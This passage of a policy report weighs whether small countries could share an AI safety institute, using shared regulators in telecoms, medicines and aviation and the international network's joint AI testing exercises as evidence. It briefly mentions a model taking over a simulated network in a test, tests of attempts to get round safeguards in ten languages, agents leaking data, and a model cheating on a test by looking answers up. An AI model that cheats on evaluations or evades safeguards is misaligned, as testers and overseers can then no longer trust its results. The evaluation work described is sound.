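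That result seems to conflict with older work on the same country. Krieger and Meierrieks cite Andrews and Boyne (2009), who found that larger English councils had lower administrative costs. But two small councils that share an office still have two sets of rules, and both need someone to check the office's work, whereas a council that is large from the start has one payroll office and one set of rules. So it is quite possible that size lowers administrative costs but sharing an office does not.

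Councils in Elston and Dixon's study decided for themselves whether to share, a weakness that the Danish reform largely avoided. If those under the most financial pressure joined first, sharing might look better than it was because they were already cutting administration, or worse because they were badly run. Accounting is another difficulty, because a council that moves ten clerks to a shared office may record the fee it pays that office under a different heading.

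Cooperation between municipalities has a better record with some services. In *Inter-municipal cooperation and costs*, Germà Bel and Mildred Warner (2015) reviewed the research and concluded that the savings depend on the service, the size of the municipalities and how they organise the work. The evidence of savings was strongest for waste collection, where a small town cannot keep a lorry and its crew busy all week.

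*Does Inter-Municipal Cooperation Really Reduce Delivery Costs?* (Bel and Sebő, 2021) uses meta-regression, which treats the results of earlier studies as data, to identify what the studies that found savings have in common. Cooperation was more likely to save money for small municipalities, and for those that handed the work to a separate body above them instead of running it jointly. Many of the underlying studies cover waste collection in a few European countries. The average result could also be too favourable, because researchers may be less inclined to publish a study that finds no savings.

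These findings are encouraging for an institute shared by very small countries. A biologist with two models a year to test is underused, much as the lorry is. The findings also support a shared body with its own director and budget over a committee of national teams that have to agree on each test.

The failures are relevant too, because the earlier estimate of savings from pooling assumed that each member stops doing what it pays the shared institute to do. Suppose a country keeps a fraction *r* of those functions at home, because it doesn't trust the partners or cannot dismiss its own staff. Its saving, before coordination costs, is then

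*F*(1 − 1/*K* − *r*)

When eight members share a cost of $6 million, each saves $5.25 million if it keeps none of that spending at home, $2.25 million if it keeps half, and nothing if it keeps seven eighths. Tailoring also reduces the savings, since eight governments that each want their own version of a test will raise *F* for everyone.

An AI institute should suffer less from this than a payroll office. Payroll has to follow each employer's contracts, grades and pension rules, so tailoring is hard to refuse. A simulated network attack is the same in Reykjavik and Tallinn, and members would need their own versions mainly for language and local systems. Payroll also had less to gain from sharing, because a department with 10,000 employees has probably already spread most of its fixed costs, while a country with four AI specialists has not. But employees notice when a payroll office pays them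 late, whereas a government may not notice for years that an institute's tests are poor.

### Data protection authorities

Privacy regulators resemble AI safety institutes more closely than payroll offices or municipalities do. Every member of the European Union must have an independent data protection authority to enforce the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the Union's privacy law. Malta's authority has the same duties as Germany's, which include handling complaints, investigating companies, advising the government and taking part in joint decisions. The authorities also need technical and legal experts whom private companies want to hire.

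The table uses rounded 2020 staff numbers that the authorities gave the European Data Protection Board, the body in which they coordinate. Several authorities have grown since, but the proportions are clear enough.

| Country | Population | Staff | Staff per million people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malta | 0.51 million | 15 | 29 |
| Luxembourg | 0.63 million | 50 | 79 |
| Estonia | 1.33 million | 20 | 15 |
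| Ireland | 5.0 million | 175 | 35 |
| Sweden | 10.3 million | 90 | 9 |
| Germany | 83 million | 1,000 | 12 |

Malta has more than three times as many staff per person as Sweden, though Sweden's authority is six times as large. One way to summarise the pattern is to assume that staff grow in proportion to population raised to some power *b*:

*S = aNᵇ*

If *b* is 1, staff numbers rise in proportion to population, and if *b* is 0, every country needs the same number of staff. The best fit for these six countries is about 0.73, so a country with twice the population has about 66% more staff. The 95% range for *b* is about 0.3 to 1.2, which includes 1, so data from six countries can't rule out a proportional rise.

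Three of the six also distort the result. Germany's figure covers a federal authority and separate authorities in the 16 states, each with its own head, lawyers and computer systems. Germany has chosen to pay these fixed costs many times over, which helps explain why it has more staff per resident than Sweden.

Ireland and Luxembourg are unusual because of the companies based there. A company that operates across the EU deals mainly with the authority of the country where it has its European headquarters. Meta, Google, Apple and TikTok have theirs in Ireland, while Amazon and PayPal have theirs in Luxembourg. The Irish authority therefore leads investigations into services that hundreds of millions of Europeans use. The Luxembourg authority, with about 50 people, fined Amazon €746 million in 2021.

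Without those three, a straight line through Malta and Sweden gives a fixed core of about 11 staff, plus 7.7 for every million inhabitants. It predicts 21 staff for Estonia, which has about 20. It also predicts 50 for Ireland and 16 for Luxembourg, so roughly 70% of the posts in each seem to be due to something other than population. The multinationals are the obvious explanation, though both countries are also rich enough to afford large authorities without them. With so few countries, the core of 11 is a rough estimate and may be several posts too high or too low.

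Staff numbers also reflect what governments agreed to pay for, which may be less than the work requires. Most of the authorities told the Board they had too few staff. If small countries are the most understaffed, the true fixed core is more than 11 staff, and Malta's authority copes by leaving work undone. Slovenia's nuclear regulator did this by inspecting lower-risk sites less often.

An AI safety institute resembles the Irish authority more than the Swedish one, because most of its work comes from foreign companies and depends little on the number of residents. But the Irish authority has to take the cases that arrive, while an institute in Tallinn could keep its costs near the fixed core by testing two models a year and leaving the rest to others.

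An AI safety institute would find its core posts harder to fill than a privacy regulator does. Much of a privacy regulator's work is legal, and every European country trains lawyers. Privacy law has also changed slowly since 2018, so what a new employee learns stays useful. Privacy regulators can order a company to hand over information, so even a small authority can do its job when the company would prefer to ignore it. Malta's privacy regulator, with 15 staff, shows that a country of half a million people can sustain a small expert body when the law requires one and gives it powers. An institute that depends on voluntary access to models would have neither advantage.

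## Case histories of regulators shared between countries

Malta runs its own privacy regulator because EU law requires one. Where no such law applies, small countries have sometimes set up joint regulators with their neighbours. A few have lasted more than twenty years, others have struggled to get funding, and one never opened.

### Telecoms in the eastern Caribbean

In May 2000, Dominica, Grenada, St Kitts and Nevis, Saint Lucia, and St Vincent and the Grenadines signed a treaty to create the Eastern Caribbean Telecommunications Authority (ECTEL). The five countries together have a little over half a million people. They wanted to open their telephone markets to competition, so each needed engineers who could plan radio frequencies, economists who could work out fair prices, and lawyers who could draft licences.

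Under the treaty, reproduced in the Parliament of Grenada's *Eastern Caribbean Telecommunications Authority Treaty Act* (2000), a central office called the Directorate manages the radio spectrum for all five states. It also drafts regulations, recommends prices and reviews applications from companies that want their own licence. Each state must also keep a national telecommunications commission. The Directorate can advise a state to grant or revoke a licence, but the state's own minister decides. The five telecoms ministers sit on ECTEL's council, which approves the authority's budget by majority vote.

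ECTEL gets most of its money from fees companies pay to use radio frequencies. If the fees fall short, the members must cover the deficit within 60 days of a written request, and they get back any surplus. A member that falls more than one annual payment behind can lose its vote. A member can leave at a year's notice, but it must pay what it owes and cannot claim its share of the assets until ECTEL closes. These rules protect ECTEL from a sudden loss of income, but a year's notice gives little security to a specialist deciding whether to move to Saint Lucia.

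ECTEL's *Annual Report 2015* (2017) shows how small the central body is. In the year to September 2015 it received EC$6.56 million in spectrum fees, after deductions, and spent EC$6.54 million (about US$2.4 million), or roughly US$4.60 per resident of the five states. Dominica, with some 70,000 people, would have paid about US$35 per head to run the same office on its own.

Spending had risen by 31% in a year, so the fees now barely covered it. ECTEL still had reserves from better years, but in 2015 it allotted EC$11 million of them to the member states, enough to have funded the Directorate for about 20 months. In the same report, ECTEL's managers wrote that their staff were stretched and that they still needed experts in research and policy.

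Little had improved a year later. According to ECTEL's *Annual Report 2016* (2018), the Directorate and the national commissions asked for budget increases larger than the expected growth in revenue. The organisation chart shows just over 20 posts, about seven of them for engineers, economists and lawyers. The technical department had a director and one post for an engineer, who was also the spectrum officer. Managers reported that they lacked staff and tools, particularly for spectrum work. Mould at ECTEL's headquarters had increased staff absences, and ECTEL had to pay to remove it, although the treaty requires the host government to provide and maintain suitable accommodation.

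None of this threatened ECTEL's survival. It ended the 2016 financial year with an EC$1.1 million surplus and EC$16 million in cash. But its member governments get back whatever it doesn't spend, so they have little reason to let it hire a second engineer.

Sharing the Directorate has not made the national commissions cheap. The NTRC, the commission in St Vincent and the Grenadines, serves about 100,000 people and lists 14 staff and an intern in its 2025 report. Its running costs that year were EC$2.46 million, or roughly $9 per resident, about twice what the Directorate cost per resident ten years earlier. Some of its work has to be local, such as dealing with customers and bringing internet access to poor households. Still, the five states share the smaller part of the total cost. The NTRC also names insufficient funding from ECTEL and difficulty keeping staff among the threats it faces.

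With fee income, ECTEL no longer has to ask five finance ministries for money each year, but it depends on the companies paying on time. ECTEL beat its 2016 collection target by EC$0.67 million, and about three quarters of the excess came from debts it had doubted it would recover. ECTEL's *105BD 1 General Part Meeting Agenda* (2025) shows that unpaid accounts were still before the board in December 2025. In August 2026, the NTRC's *Consultation Paper on the Review of Annual Spectrum Fees* (2026) asked for comments on changing the fees.

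New laws take a long time because ECTEL can only draft and recommend them, and the parliaments of all five member states have to pass them. ECTEL had a draft Electronic Communications Bill ready for its members by 2016. Searchlight (2023) reports that ministers were still receiving updates on the bill's progress in the member states more than six years later. In its 2025 report, the NTRC still called its legal framework outdated.

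The Eastern Caribbean Telecommunications Authority (ECTEL) is the best example of a technical body shared by very small states. By 2026 its council had reached its 49th meeting and still had ministers from five states, according to Caribbean Times' *Eastern Caribbean Telecommunications Authority to host 49th council meeting*.

### Food and medicines in Australia and New Zealand

Australia and New Zealand agreed in 1995 to write food standards together. Their joint agency, now called Food Standards Australia New Zealand, operates under Australian law and has offices in Canberra and Wellington. It drafts rules on ingredients, additives and labels. Ministers from New Zealand, the Australian federal government and the Australian states and territories can accept a draft, reject it or ask for changes. Each country's authorities enforce the rules. The two governments provide most of the agency's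 money, with Australia paying by far the larger share.

New Zealand can opt out of a joint standard for reasons such as health, culture or trade with other countries. The joint system has survived disagreements over folic acid and infant formula. Australia has required folic acid in most bread-making flour since 2009, to prevent birth defects. New Zealand put off the same requirement that year and introduced its own only in 2023. In 2024 it opted out of a new standard for infant formula because its government thought the labelling rules would harm exporters.

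Australia and New Zealand failed to set up a shared regulator for medicines. They agreed in December 2003 to regulate medicines and medical devices jointly, according to LabOnline's *No more ANZ therapeutic products regulator* (2014). The plan stalled in 2007, when New Zealand's government could not find enough votes in parliament, partly because of opposition to stricter rules for herbal remedies and other complementary medicines.

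In 2011 the prime ministers of Australia and New Zealand revived the plan. Medsafe (2012), New Zealand's medicines regulator, explained that a single agency would replace both Medsafe and its Australian counterpart over five years, and that companies would go through one approval process for both countries. *Australia, New Zealand Launch Next Phase of Regulatory Harmonization Effort* (Zornoza, 2013) reported that the regulators announced the next phase of joint work in November 2013 and that it was to take two and a half years. The two health ministers cancelled the whole project a year later.

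Australia and New Zealand ended their plans for a joint regulatory agency after a review of the costs and benefits to each country. The review found that neither would gain enough, according to FDAnews' *Australia, New Zealand End Plans for Joint Regulatory Agency*. New Zealand's health minister, Jonathan Coleman, said that separate systems served each country's interests best.

A consultant quoted by Pink Sheet (2014) gave a more specific explanation. New Zealand did not review medical devices before sale and relied on approvals from abroad, so merging with the Australian regulator would have added checks and costs. People who advise manufacturers tend to dislike extra checks, but he was probably right about the cost, because New Zealand already got much of the review work free from foreign regulators and had little to save by pooling it.

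The food system also required much less change. It merged the writing of rules but left enforcement to each country, whereas the medicines plan would have closed two working regulators. A New Zealand minister could seek an exemption from a single food standard, while opponents of the rules on herbal remedies had to block the entire medicines agency. Food producers in the two countries sell a great deal to each other and benefit from using one label, but both countries import most of their medicines from elsewhere.

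Two cases are too few to show which difference decided the outcome. The opt-out is supported by the most direct evidence, because New Zealand has used it in disputes that could otherwise have damaged the joint system. After the medicines plan failed, the two governments chose looser cooperation. The NZ Herald reports that they would set up a new information-sharing arrangement and formalise mutual recognition.

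### Sharing out the assessment of medicines in Europe

The European Union has a joint medicines agency but kept its national ones. The European Medicines Agency (EMA), which opened in 1995, organises the assessment of most new medicines, and scientists at the national authorities do most of the work.

A company that wants to sell a new cancer drug must apply to the European Medicines Agency (EMA). A committee with a member from every EU country, Iceland and Norway then appoints one member, the rapporteur, to lead the assessment and another, from a different country, as co-rapporteur. Experts at the rapporteur's national authority study the company's laboratory work and clinical trials and write a report, and the co-rapporteur's team provides a second opinion. The other members comment, the company answers questions, and the committee gives its opinion within 210 days, excluding the time the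 company takes to reply. The European Commission makes the final decision, which applies throughout the Union, including in countries such as Malta that may lack the experts to assess the drug themselves.

The company pays a fee to the EMA, which passes part of it on to the authorities that did the work. Until the end of 2024, the rapporteur's and co-rapporteur's authorities usually split half the basic fee equally. That fee was about €300,000 in 2021, so each authority received around €75,000. This would have paid the average salary at Slovenia's nuclear regulator for about 21 months, but a senior specialist's salary at the British AI institute for only five. Since 2025, a new EU regulation has set the payment for each kind of procedure according to its estimated cost.

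These payments let a small country support more experts than its own market needs. Sweden and the Netherlands have long led far more assessments than expected for their populations. The smallest countries lead few, since a full assessment requires specialists in manufacturing quality, animal studies, clinical trials and statistics. Multinational assessment teams, which the EMA introduced in 2013, make it easier for them to take part, because a rapporteur can bring in experts from several national authorities. A country with one good statistician and no toxicologist can still contribute to an assessment and earn part of the fee.

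Brexit tested how well the system could cope with losing a member. Britain's regulators had been among the busiest assessors, and in 2018 the EMA had to transfer responsibility for more than 370 medicines from them to authorities in other countries. It could do so because those authorities had their own assessors. If all the experts had worked in one place, the system would have depended more on the host country.

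The European method saves less than a full merger would, because every country still pays for a national authority with its own director, lawyers and inspectors. The saving comes from assessing each new drug once instead of 27 times, which requires a good deal of coordination. Five Caribbean states could hardly run such a system by themselves, since it needs several authorities strong enough to lead.

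### Relying on another regulator's decision

A country can also save work by using an assessment that a foreign regulator has already made. Under the World Health Organization (WHO)'s 2021 good reliance practices for medicines, an authority may give significant weight to another's assessment but remains responsible for its own decision. It should be open about when and why it relies on others, and it needs enough competence to judge whether a foreign assessment fits local conditions. Recognition goes further, because the authority accepts the foreign decision as it stands.

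The Caribbean Regulatory System applies reliance on behalf of the 15 member states of the Caribbean Community, which have about 17 million people. It is a unit of the Caribbean Public Health Agency in Trinidad. Liberti, Extavour and colleagues (2020), in *An evaluation of the Caribbean regulatory system centralized assessment process for medicines*, describe how it handles an application:

1. A company chooses a medicine that one of ten reference authorities has already approved. These include the EMA, the American and Brazilian regulators and the WHO's own approval programme.
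2. The company sends the file to the unit, either directly or through a member state, with a letter stating that the product is exactly the same as the approved one.
3. A pharmacist checks the foreign approval, the factories and the evidence that a generic works like the original. The pharmacist also checks how well the product keeps in a hot, humid climate, which a regulator in Canada has no need to ask about.
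4. If the pharmacist has questions, the clock stops and the company has 14 days to answer. The target for the whole assessment is 90 days.
5. If the result is favourable, the agency issues a certificate recommending the medicine. Each government then has 60 days to accept or reject it.

The unit started with one full-time officer and one or two part-time ones. The full-time officer left at the end of 2017, and a part-timer did the work until a successor arrived in March 2018.

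| Median time in days | 2017 (10 products) | 2018 (11 products) |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting for assessment to start | 14.5 | 48 |
| Assessment | 37 | 66 |
| Total until the company heard the decision | 57.5 | 148 |

The departure was probably the main reason for the delay, since waiting and assessment times fell back to their 2017 levels in the second half of 2018. It may not be the only reason, because the unit also received more applications in 2018 that needed a new kind of check. The samples for both years are also tiny. Still, a vacancy of about three months in one post seems to have delayed medicines for 15 countries, as we would expect from the earlier calculation about teams with one expert per field.

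Nobody has measured how much time the unit saves. The saving could be large, because RAPS's *Caribbean Regulatory System Begins Recommending* reports that some member states had no medicines regulator and that at least one had a backlog of more than 200 drugs. But the times in the table only run until the unit makes its recommendation, and Liberti and colleagues had no figures on how many governments then approved the medicines. One of the four researchers also worked for the unit, and the unit's staff supplied the data, although an outside centre checked them.

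The unit has since produced a lot for its size. By June 2025 it had recommended 353 products and shared 742 safety reports with member states, according to The Voice's *CARPHA strengthens medicine and vaccine oversight across the Caribbean* (2025). It made only 13 of those recommendations in 2025.

The unit's funding is less secure than ECTEL's. The Gates Foundation paid for it at first, and companies' fees were meant to take over. The unit had begun to charge fees by 2020, but one of its staff told DIA Global Forum that the foundation and the Pan American Health Organization (PAHO) were still funding it. In 2025, PAHO held a workshop on turning the unit into a more efficient regional regulator (PAHO, 2025). A company will pay a high fee only if a recommendation reliably leads to approval in most of the 15 markets, so the unit's income depends on governments that are free to ignore its advice.

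### Aviation safety in the Pacific

The Pacific Aviation Safety Office (PASO) has struggled most with money and staff. Pacific island states founded it because few of them had enough work to keep qualified aviation inspectors busy. According to PASO, ten states had signed its treaty by 2019, ranging from Papua New Guinea, with several million people, to Niue, with fewer than 2,000. The office lends them inspectors and advises them on meeting international standards, but each state remains responsible for its own aviation.

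Scoop's *Positive Outlook Forecast For Pacific Aviation Safety And Security Services* reports that PASO's inspectors completed 519 days of audit work in 2019, 239 in 2020, when the pandemic closed borders, and 683 in 2021. If an inspector spends 200 days a year on audits, the 2021 work would occupy more than three inspectors. Divided among ten states, it averages 68 days each, or about a third of one inspector's audit time. The Pacific states therefore have a strong reason to share inspectors.

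The office nevertheless started badly. The Asian Development Bank's review of its own project to set up PASO, *Establishment of the Pacific Aviation Safety Office Project (Pacific Region)*, found that early management was weak and had needed more help to put basic systems in place. Some member states wanted better and more transparent financial management. PASO's council could have supervised the office through its finance and technical committees, but had not made full use of them.

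PASO also depended on highly experienced staff from richer countries. The ADB expected training Pacific islanders to replace them would take many years and extra money. But it saw an advantage in PASO over hiring another country's inspection service, because PASO's advisers worked only for its members and could help them fix the problems an audit found.

The World Bank then gave $2.2 million for reform in 2013, as its *Pacific Aviation Safety Office Reform* (2013) records, and a further $2.15 million in 2017, according to the Early Warning System's *Pacific Aviation Safety Office Reform Project Additional Financing*. Corporate Travel Community's *World Bank approves additional funding for Pacific Aviation Safety Office* (2018) reports another $3.5 million a year later. The total is just under $8 million, besides help from Australia and New Zealand.

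When the project ended, PASO (2022) called it an "outstanding success story" that had made the office a high-functioning regional organisation. The rise in audit days supports this to some extent, but the finances still looked fragile several years later. PASO (2025) still thanked Australia, New Zealand and the World Bank for their support. In 2026 ICAO, the UN agency that sets international aviation standards, said the office had yet to develop, among other things, a sustainable model for funding and staffing. It also wanted the members to amend the treaty and harmonise their regulations, because differences in regulations caused duplicate work and made it harder for PASO to carry out tasks for the states.

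### What helped shared regulators last

| Body | Who takes the final decision | Main source of money | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECTEL | Each state | Spectrum fees | Running since 2000 |
| Food Standards Australia New Zealand | Ministers jointly, with opt-outs for New Zealand | The two governments | Joint system running since the 1990s |
| Joint medicines agency | The agency, for both countries | – | Abandoned in 2014 |
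| European Medicines Agency | European Commission | Company fees | Running since 1995 |
| Caribbean Regulatory System | Each state | Grants and some fees | Running, with insecure funding |
| PASO | Each state | Members and donors | Running, with insecure funding |

How dependable the funding is seems to matter more than where it comes from. ECTEL and the EMA live largely on fees from companies that cannot operate or sell without permission. The food agency has little fee income, but Australia would need to write food standards even if New Zealand left, so it has its own reason to keep paying. The two bodies with insecure funding both relied on donors, whose grants run out after a few years.

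The governments abandoned the medicines agency before it had any costs, because at least one of them expected to be worse off if it joined. More money would not have saved it. It was also the only one of the six that required its members to close regulators they already had. The EMA and the food agency left most national work in place, and ECTEL's members created their national commissions alongside the central body.

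Keeping national regulators alongside a shared one makes sharing easier to agree to but reduces the savings. The Danish municipalities saved on administration because they closed duplicate offices, whereas each ECTEL member still pays for its own commission and every EU country still has its own medicines authority. A government cannot have both the full savings from a joint AI institute and full control at home.

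Letting each country make the final decision probably helps persuade governments to join a shared regulator, but it doesn't ensure that the regulator works well. The Caribbean medicines unit and PASO left all decisions to their members and still struggled. EU countries accept binding decisions on medicines, but they belong to a union with a common court and extensive shared law. New Zealand and Australia have neither, and an institute shared by Iceland, Estonia and New Zealand wouldn't have them either.

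All three bodies that serve very small states had staffing problems. ECTEL had one post for an engineer below the head of its technical department, the Caribbean unit had one full-time officer, and PASO had to import its experts. Pooling had raised the number of specialists from none to one or two in some fields, which is still too few to cover a resignation. Countries that share an institute should therefore agree on a minimum number of experts before they set a savings target.

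Six cases are too few to separate these causes. Like the sample of existing AI institutes, they also leave out most of the countries that considered the idea and dropped it.

### Where AI differs

All of these regulators have a standard for judging what they inspect. PASO's auditors use international aviation standards, and the EMA's assessors can check whether a drug beat a placebo in a properly run trial. AI has no agreed threshold for when a model is too dangerous. When Mythos Preview took over the British institute's simulated network in three of ten attempts, Estonia had no international standard for judging whether that result was acceptable.

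Reliance in the Caribbean sense also needs a foreign decision to rely on. The pharmacist in Trinidad starts with a medicine that a trusted authority has already approved. The British AI institute does not issue approvals, so another country can use its measurements but must judge for itself what they mean. That takes more expertise than checking that a product matches an existing approval.

An institute that relied on a foreign test would find it difficult even to confirm that the test covered the same model. A drug tablet made in the same factory under the same approval should have the same contents next year, but a developer can change a model's safeguards, instructions or access to tools overnight without changing its name. The institute would need the developer to confirm which version the foreign institute had tested, and would have to repeat part of the test after each important change.

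The Caribbean procedure would be too slow as well. In its better year it took a median of 57.5 days to reach a recommendation, and governments then had up to 60 days to respond. Together these steps could take nearly four months, about as long as AI developers take to produce a new generation of models at the pace Lionel Tarassenko described in the House of Lords. Members of a shared institute couldn't consult afresh on every model, so they would have to agree in advance how to respond to each kind of result. ECTEL's experience with its communications bill suggests that they should also avoid any arrangement that needs a new law in each country whenever the technology changes.

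Secrecy makes it harder for member countries to check on an institute they share. The EMA publishes a report on every medicine it assesses, with commercially confidential details removed. Under the ECTEL treaty, the public may watch board meetings unless the board closes them for reasons such as national defence or trade secrets. Those two exceptions would cover much of what an AI institute's board discusses. Officials in the member countries would need security clearance to see the most sensitive results, and the developer would have to agree to share them more widely. In an institute with eight members, clearing just two officials per country would add 16 people who could leak a secret, and a developer that shares its models voluntarily could decide that this is too many.

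## Joint testing and regional bodies for AI

Governments already cooperate on AI testing without jointly owning an institute. The ten members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science share work for a few weeks at a time and otherwise exchange information. The European Union's common budget pays for an office that supervises the most capable models for all 27 member states. South-East Asian governments have agreed to create a regional network, which so far is mainly a plan for exchanging information. Researchers have proposed an institute for Africa.

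### What the network asks of its members

The network's members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Its technical experts first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Until December 2025, the network was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. According to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, the new name reflects members' wish to focus on the science of measuring AI, and the UK became the network's coordinator.

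Members have very few obligations to the network. According to CSIS, its founding statement, which governments signed in Seoul in May 2024, set no specific goals or mechanisms and only listed things that cooperation "may include", such as coordinating research, sharing resources and developing tests together. CSIS expected members to contribute staff time and possibly money. ECTEL's members, by contrast, must cover its deficits.

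This makes the network cheap to join but also easy to neglect. Britain presumably pays its own staff to coordinate it, and could stop. To save members money, the network held two meetings alongside large AI research conferences, one at NeurIPS in San Diego and the other in Seoul in 2026. Institutes that were already sending researchers to those conferences only had to pay for a slightly longer stay.

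Singapore is the network's smallest member by population. Estonia takes part only through the European Union, and Iceland and New Zealand do not take part.

### The 2024 pilot

In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested the same model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, to see whether they would get the same results. They didn't need Meta's permission because anyone can download Llama. Their experts met every week, and each team recorded its choices, such as how much randomness to allow in the model's answers. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) describes what happened on three public tests.

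The first, GSM8K, consists of mathematics problems for schoolchildren. All three teams showed the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step, and the American and Singaporean teams used the same examples. The model scored 96.4% in the American institute's test, 94.8% in the British one and 89.9% in Singapore's. GSM8K has 1,319 problems, so Singapore marked about 86 more answers wrong than the Americans did, far too many to be due to chance.

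The teams exchanged their code and the full records of the model's answers. They found that their software differed in how it extracted the model's final answer and in how long it let the model's responses run. After corrections, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%, so more than 60% of the mistakes it had first counted were due to the test set-up.

Singapore could compare its result with two others. An institute working alone might have published the 89.9% figure without noticing the error, and a small institute has fewer staff to catch one. This comparison is the pilot's best evidence that cooperation helps, and it required no common budget.

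On the second test, SQuAD2.0, the teams deliberately gave the model different instructions. The test checks reading comprehension and includes questions that the text doesn't answer, to see whether a model makes up an answer. The score, called F1, falls when the model adds wrong material or leaves out part of the right answer.

| Institute | What the model received | F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| United States | No examples, detailed instructions adjusted to the test, step-by-step reasoning | 82.7 |
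| Singapore | Four examples and basic instructions | 77.5 |
| United Kingdom | No examples and basic instructions | 73.3 |

The Americans had spent extra time improving their instructions, and the same model scored 9.4 points higher for them than for the British. An institute with four specialists will usually have less time for this than one with a hundred. Its tests would then tend to understate what models can do, which is more dangerous than overstating it when testing whether a model can help with a cyberattack.

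The American institute alone ran the third test, MMMLU, which covers 14 languages. The model did best in English and much worse in languages with little written material online, such as Yoruba and Swahili. But the testers gave the model worked examples in English even when the questions were in other languages, so some of the gap may have come from their method. After discussing the results, members concluded that native speakers could make such tests fairer. Kenya, for instance, could provide Swahili speakers.

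The teams knew that two of the tests were probably too easy to distinguish between good models, but they wanted to study how to test together. The pilot therefore provides little evidence about whether three institutes could agree on the results of a difficult test, such as the British network attack.

Taking part need not be expensive. An institute that assigned two specialists to such a pilot full-time for six weeks would spend about $46,000 on their pay, at the $200,000 a year each assumed earlier. But a team of four would lose half its experts for those six weeks.

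### Tests in ten languages and tests of agents

The next exercise tested whether models that seem safe in English are also safe in other languages. The Australian Department of Industry's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) lists Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom as leading the exercise, with Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya and South Korea taking part. The United States, which had helped lead the pilot a few months earlier, is the only member not listed. The others ran the exercise without the country where most leading developers are based, though it helped that the models were public.

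According to the network's own report on the exercise, participants tested two such models in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Mandarin, Swahili and Telugu. They used more than 6,000 newly translated prompts on violent and non-violent crime, privacy, intellectual property and attempts to get round a model's safeguards. An AI model and human reviewers both marked the answers.

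The safeguards worked better in some languages than in others, and the differences depended on the type of harm. The AI marker was also less reliable in some languages, so an institute that uses a model to save money on marking still needs people who can check its marks in each language. Literal translation caused problems because a question about a fraud that depends on one country's banking habits may make no sense in another, and testers then learn nothing when the model fails to help.

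A small country such as Estonia could find the human reviewers for this work fairly easily. Testing two models on about 600 prompts per language produces about 1,200 answers in each language. One reviewer spending two minutes on each answer would need about 40 hours, and two reviewers marking every answer independently would need about 80 hours in total.

In July 2025 the network jointly tested AI agents. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led on cybersecurity. The Australian Department of Industry's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) points to a danger in checking only an agent's final answer. An agent might book the right flight but send the traveller's passport number to the wrong company, and a tester would discover this only by reading the record of the agent's actions.

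Participants again aimed to improve their methods, not to rank models. They drew their tasks from public tests, so the exercise produced no new measure of how dangerous the agents were. But it let institutes with little experience of agents practise on the same tasks as the British institute.

Australia took part in both exercises before it had announced an institute. It borrowed experts from Data61 (part of the national research agency, CSIRO), the University of New South Wales and three smaller organisations: Gradient Institute, Harmony Intelligence and Mileva Security Labs. New Zealand could probably put together a smaller group in the same way, but it would still need an official to decide what the country wanted from the exercise and explain the results to ministers.

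### Which costs the exercises shared

Members shared the cost of designing the tests, finding mistakes and working out what the results meant. Each still paid for its own staff, any outside experts, computing, secure premises and advice to ministers. No member could close an office because another had one.

An invented example shows how much this kind of sharing might save. Suppose it costs $60,000 to write a set of prompts and $20,000 to translate them into one language and mark the answers. Nine countries that each wrote their own prompts and tested in one language would spend $80,000 apiece. If they split the cost of writing one set equally and each paid for its own translation and marking, each would spend about $26,700, or two thirds less.

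But $53,000 is only about 0.6% of the hypothetical institute's $9 million yearly cost. Even ten such exercises a year would save each member less than 6%, and few small institutes could spare the staff for ten. Joint exercises make an institute's results more reliable and let it test more than it could alone, but they do little to help a country that can't afford an institute.

### Free software and guidance

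Free software helps more with getting started. Inspect, from the British institute, and Moonshot, from Singapore, send questions to a model, handle errors and record the answers. Both come with many public tests installed, according to *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, the guide that members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed in July 2026. The network used both tools in the pilot, partly to see how well tools from different institutes would work together.

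Using established software also makes it easier for another institute to repeat a test. If the software allowed the hypothetical institute to employ 23 staff instead of 25, it would save $400,000 a year, or about 4% of the budget. Two people would be a quarter of a team of eight, so free tools matter most to the smallest institutes.

Users of the software still have to choose a test that suits what they want to find out, write instructions for the model and decide how often to repeat each question. They also have to read enough of the records to see whether the model misunderstood the task or found a way to cheat, for example by looking up the answers online. In the pilot, three well-funded institutes got results that differed by more than six points on school mathematics, even though they had this kind of software.

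The network's guide explains how to avoid some of these mistakes. Evaluators should first try the test on a handful of questions, then use 70% to 80% of the questions to adjust their instructions and settings. They should keep the remaining 20% to 30% unseen until the final run. Otherwise they may find instructions that happen to suit those questions and report a score that the model wouldn't reach on new ones.

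Setting aside test questions for adjustments makes the final result less precise. If a test has 500 questions and a model gets half of them right, the 95% margin of error is about 4 points either way. If the evaluator keeps only a quarter of the questions for the final run, it has 125 and the margin grows to about 9 points. This split is a rule of thumb, and an evaluator with a very large test can set aside a smaller share for adjustments. But many tests in small languages are short, and making them longer requires people who speak the language.

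Companies that host the same model may run it with different settings or in a compressed form, which can noticeably change its abilities. Foreign test results may therefore not apply to the version a country uses. The guide also recommends comparing early results with published scores and investigating any large difference. An Estonian official could do this in a few days before a ministry bought access to a model that the British had tested through another host.

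The guide covers only automated tests that others have already written. It leaves out building new tests, interpreting results, red-teaming and human uplift studies, and it refers readers elsewhere for most of what is specific to testing agents. An institute needs its biologists and cyber experts for this work, which also accounts for most of the cost. Of the British institute's three tiers, a newcomer could use the guide and the free software for much of the light tier but little of the elevated one.

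Members also have not agreed on the two questions that small institutes would most like answered: whether a version of a test that uses less computing counts as good practice, and which steps an evaluator should put first when it lacks the resources to do them all.

UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises the French institute's answer to the second question. In that summary, an evaluator with limited resources should first ask what decision the test will inform and which results would change that decision, then start with light tests and go further only if they reveal something. For Estonia, a test of whether a chatbot leaks personal data in Estonian could change what a ministry buys, while repeating the British network attack would probably not change any decision.

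This advice is sensible, but a government that tests only what bears on its current decisions will not notice a danger it has not thought of. It still depends on larger institutes to look more widely and share what they find.

### The European Union's division of labour

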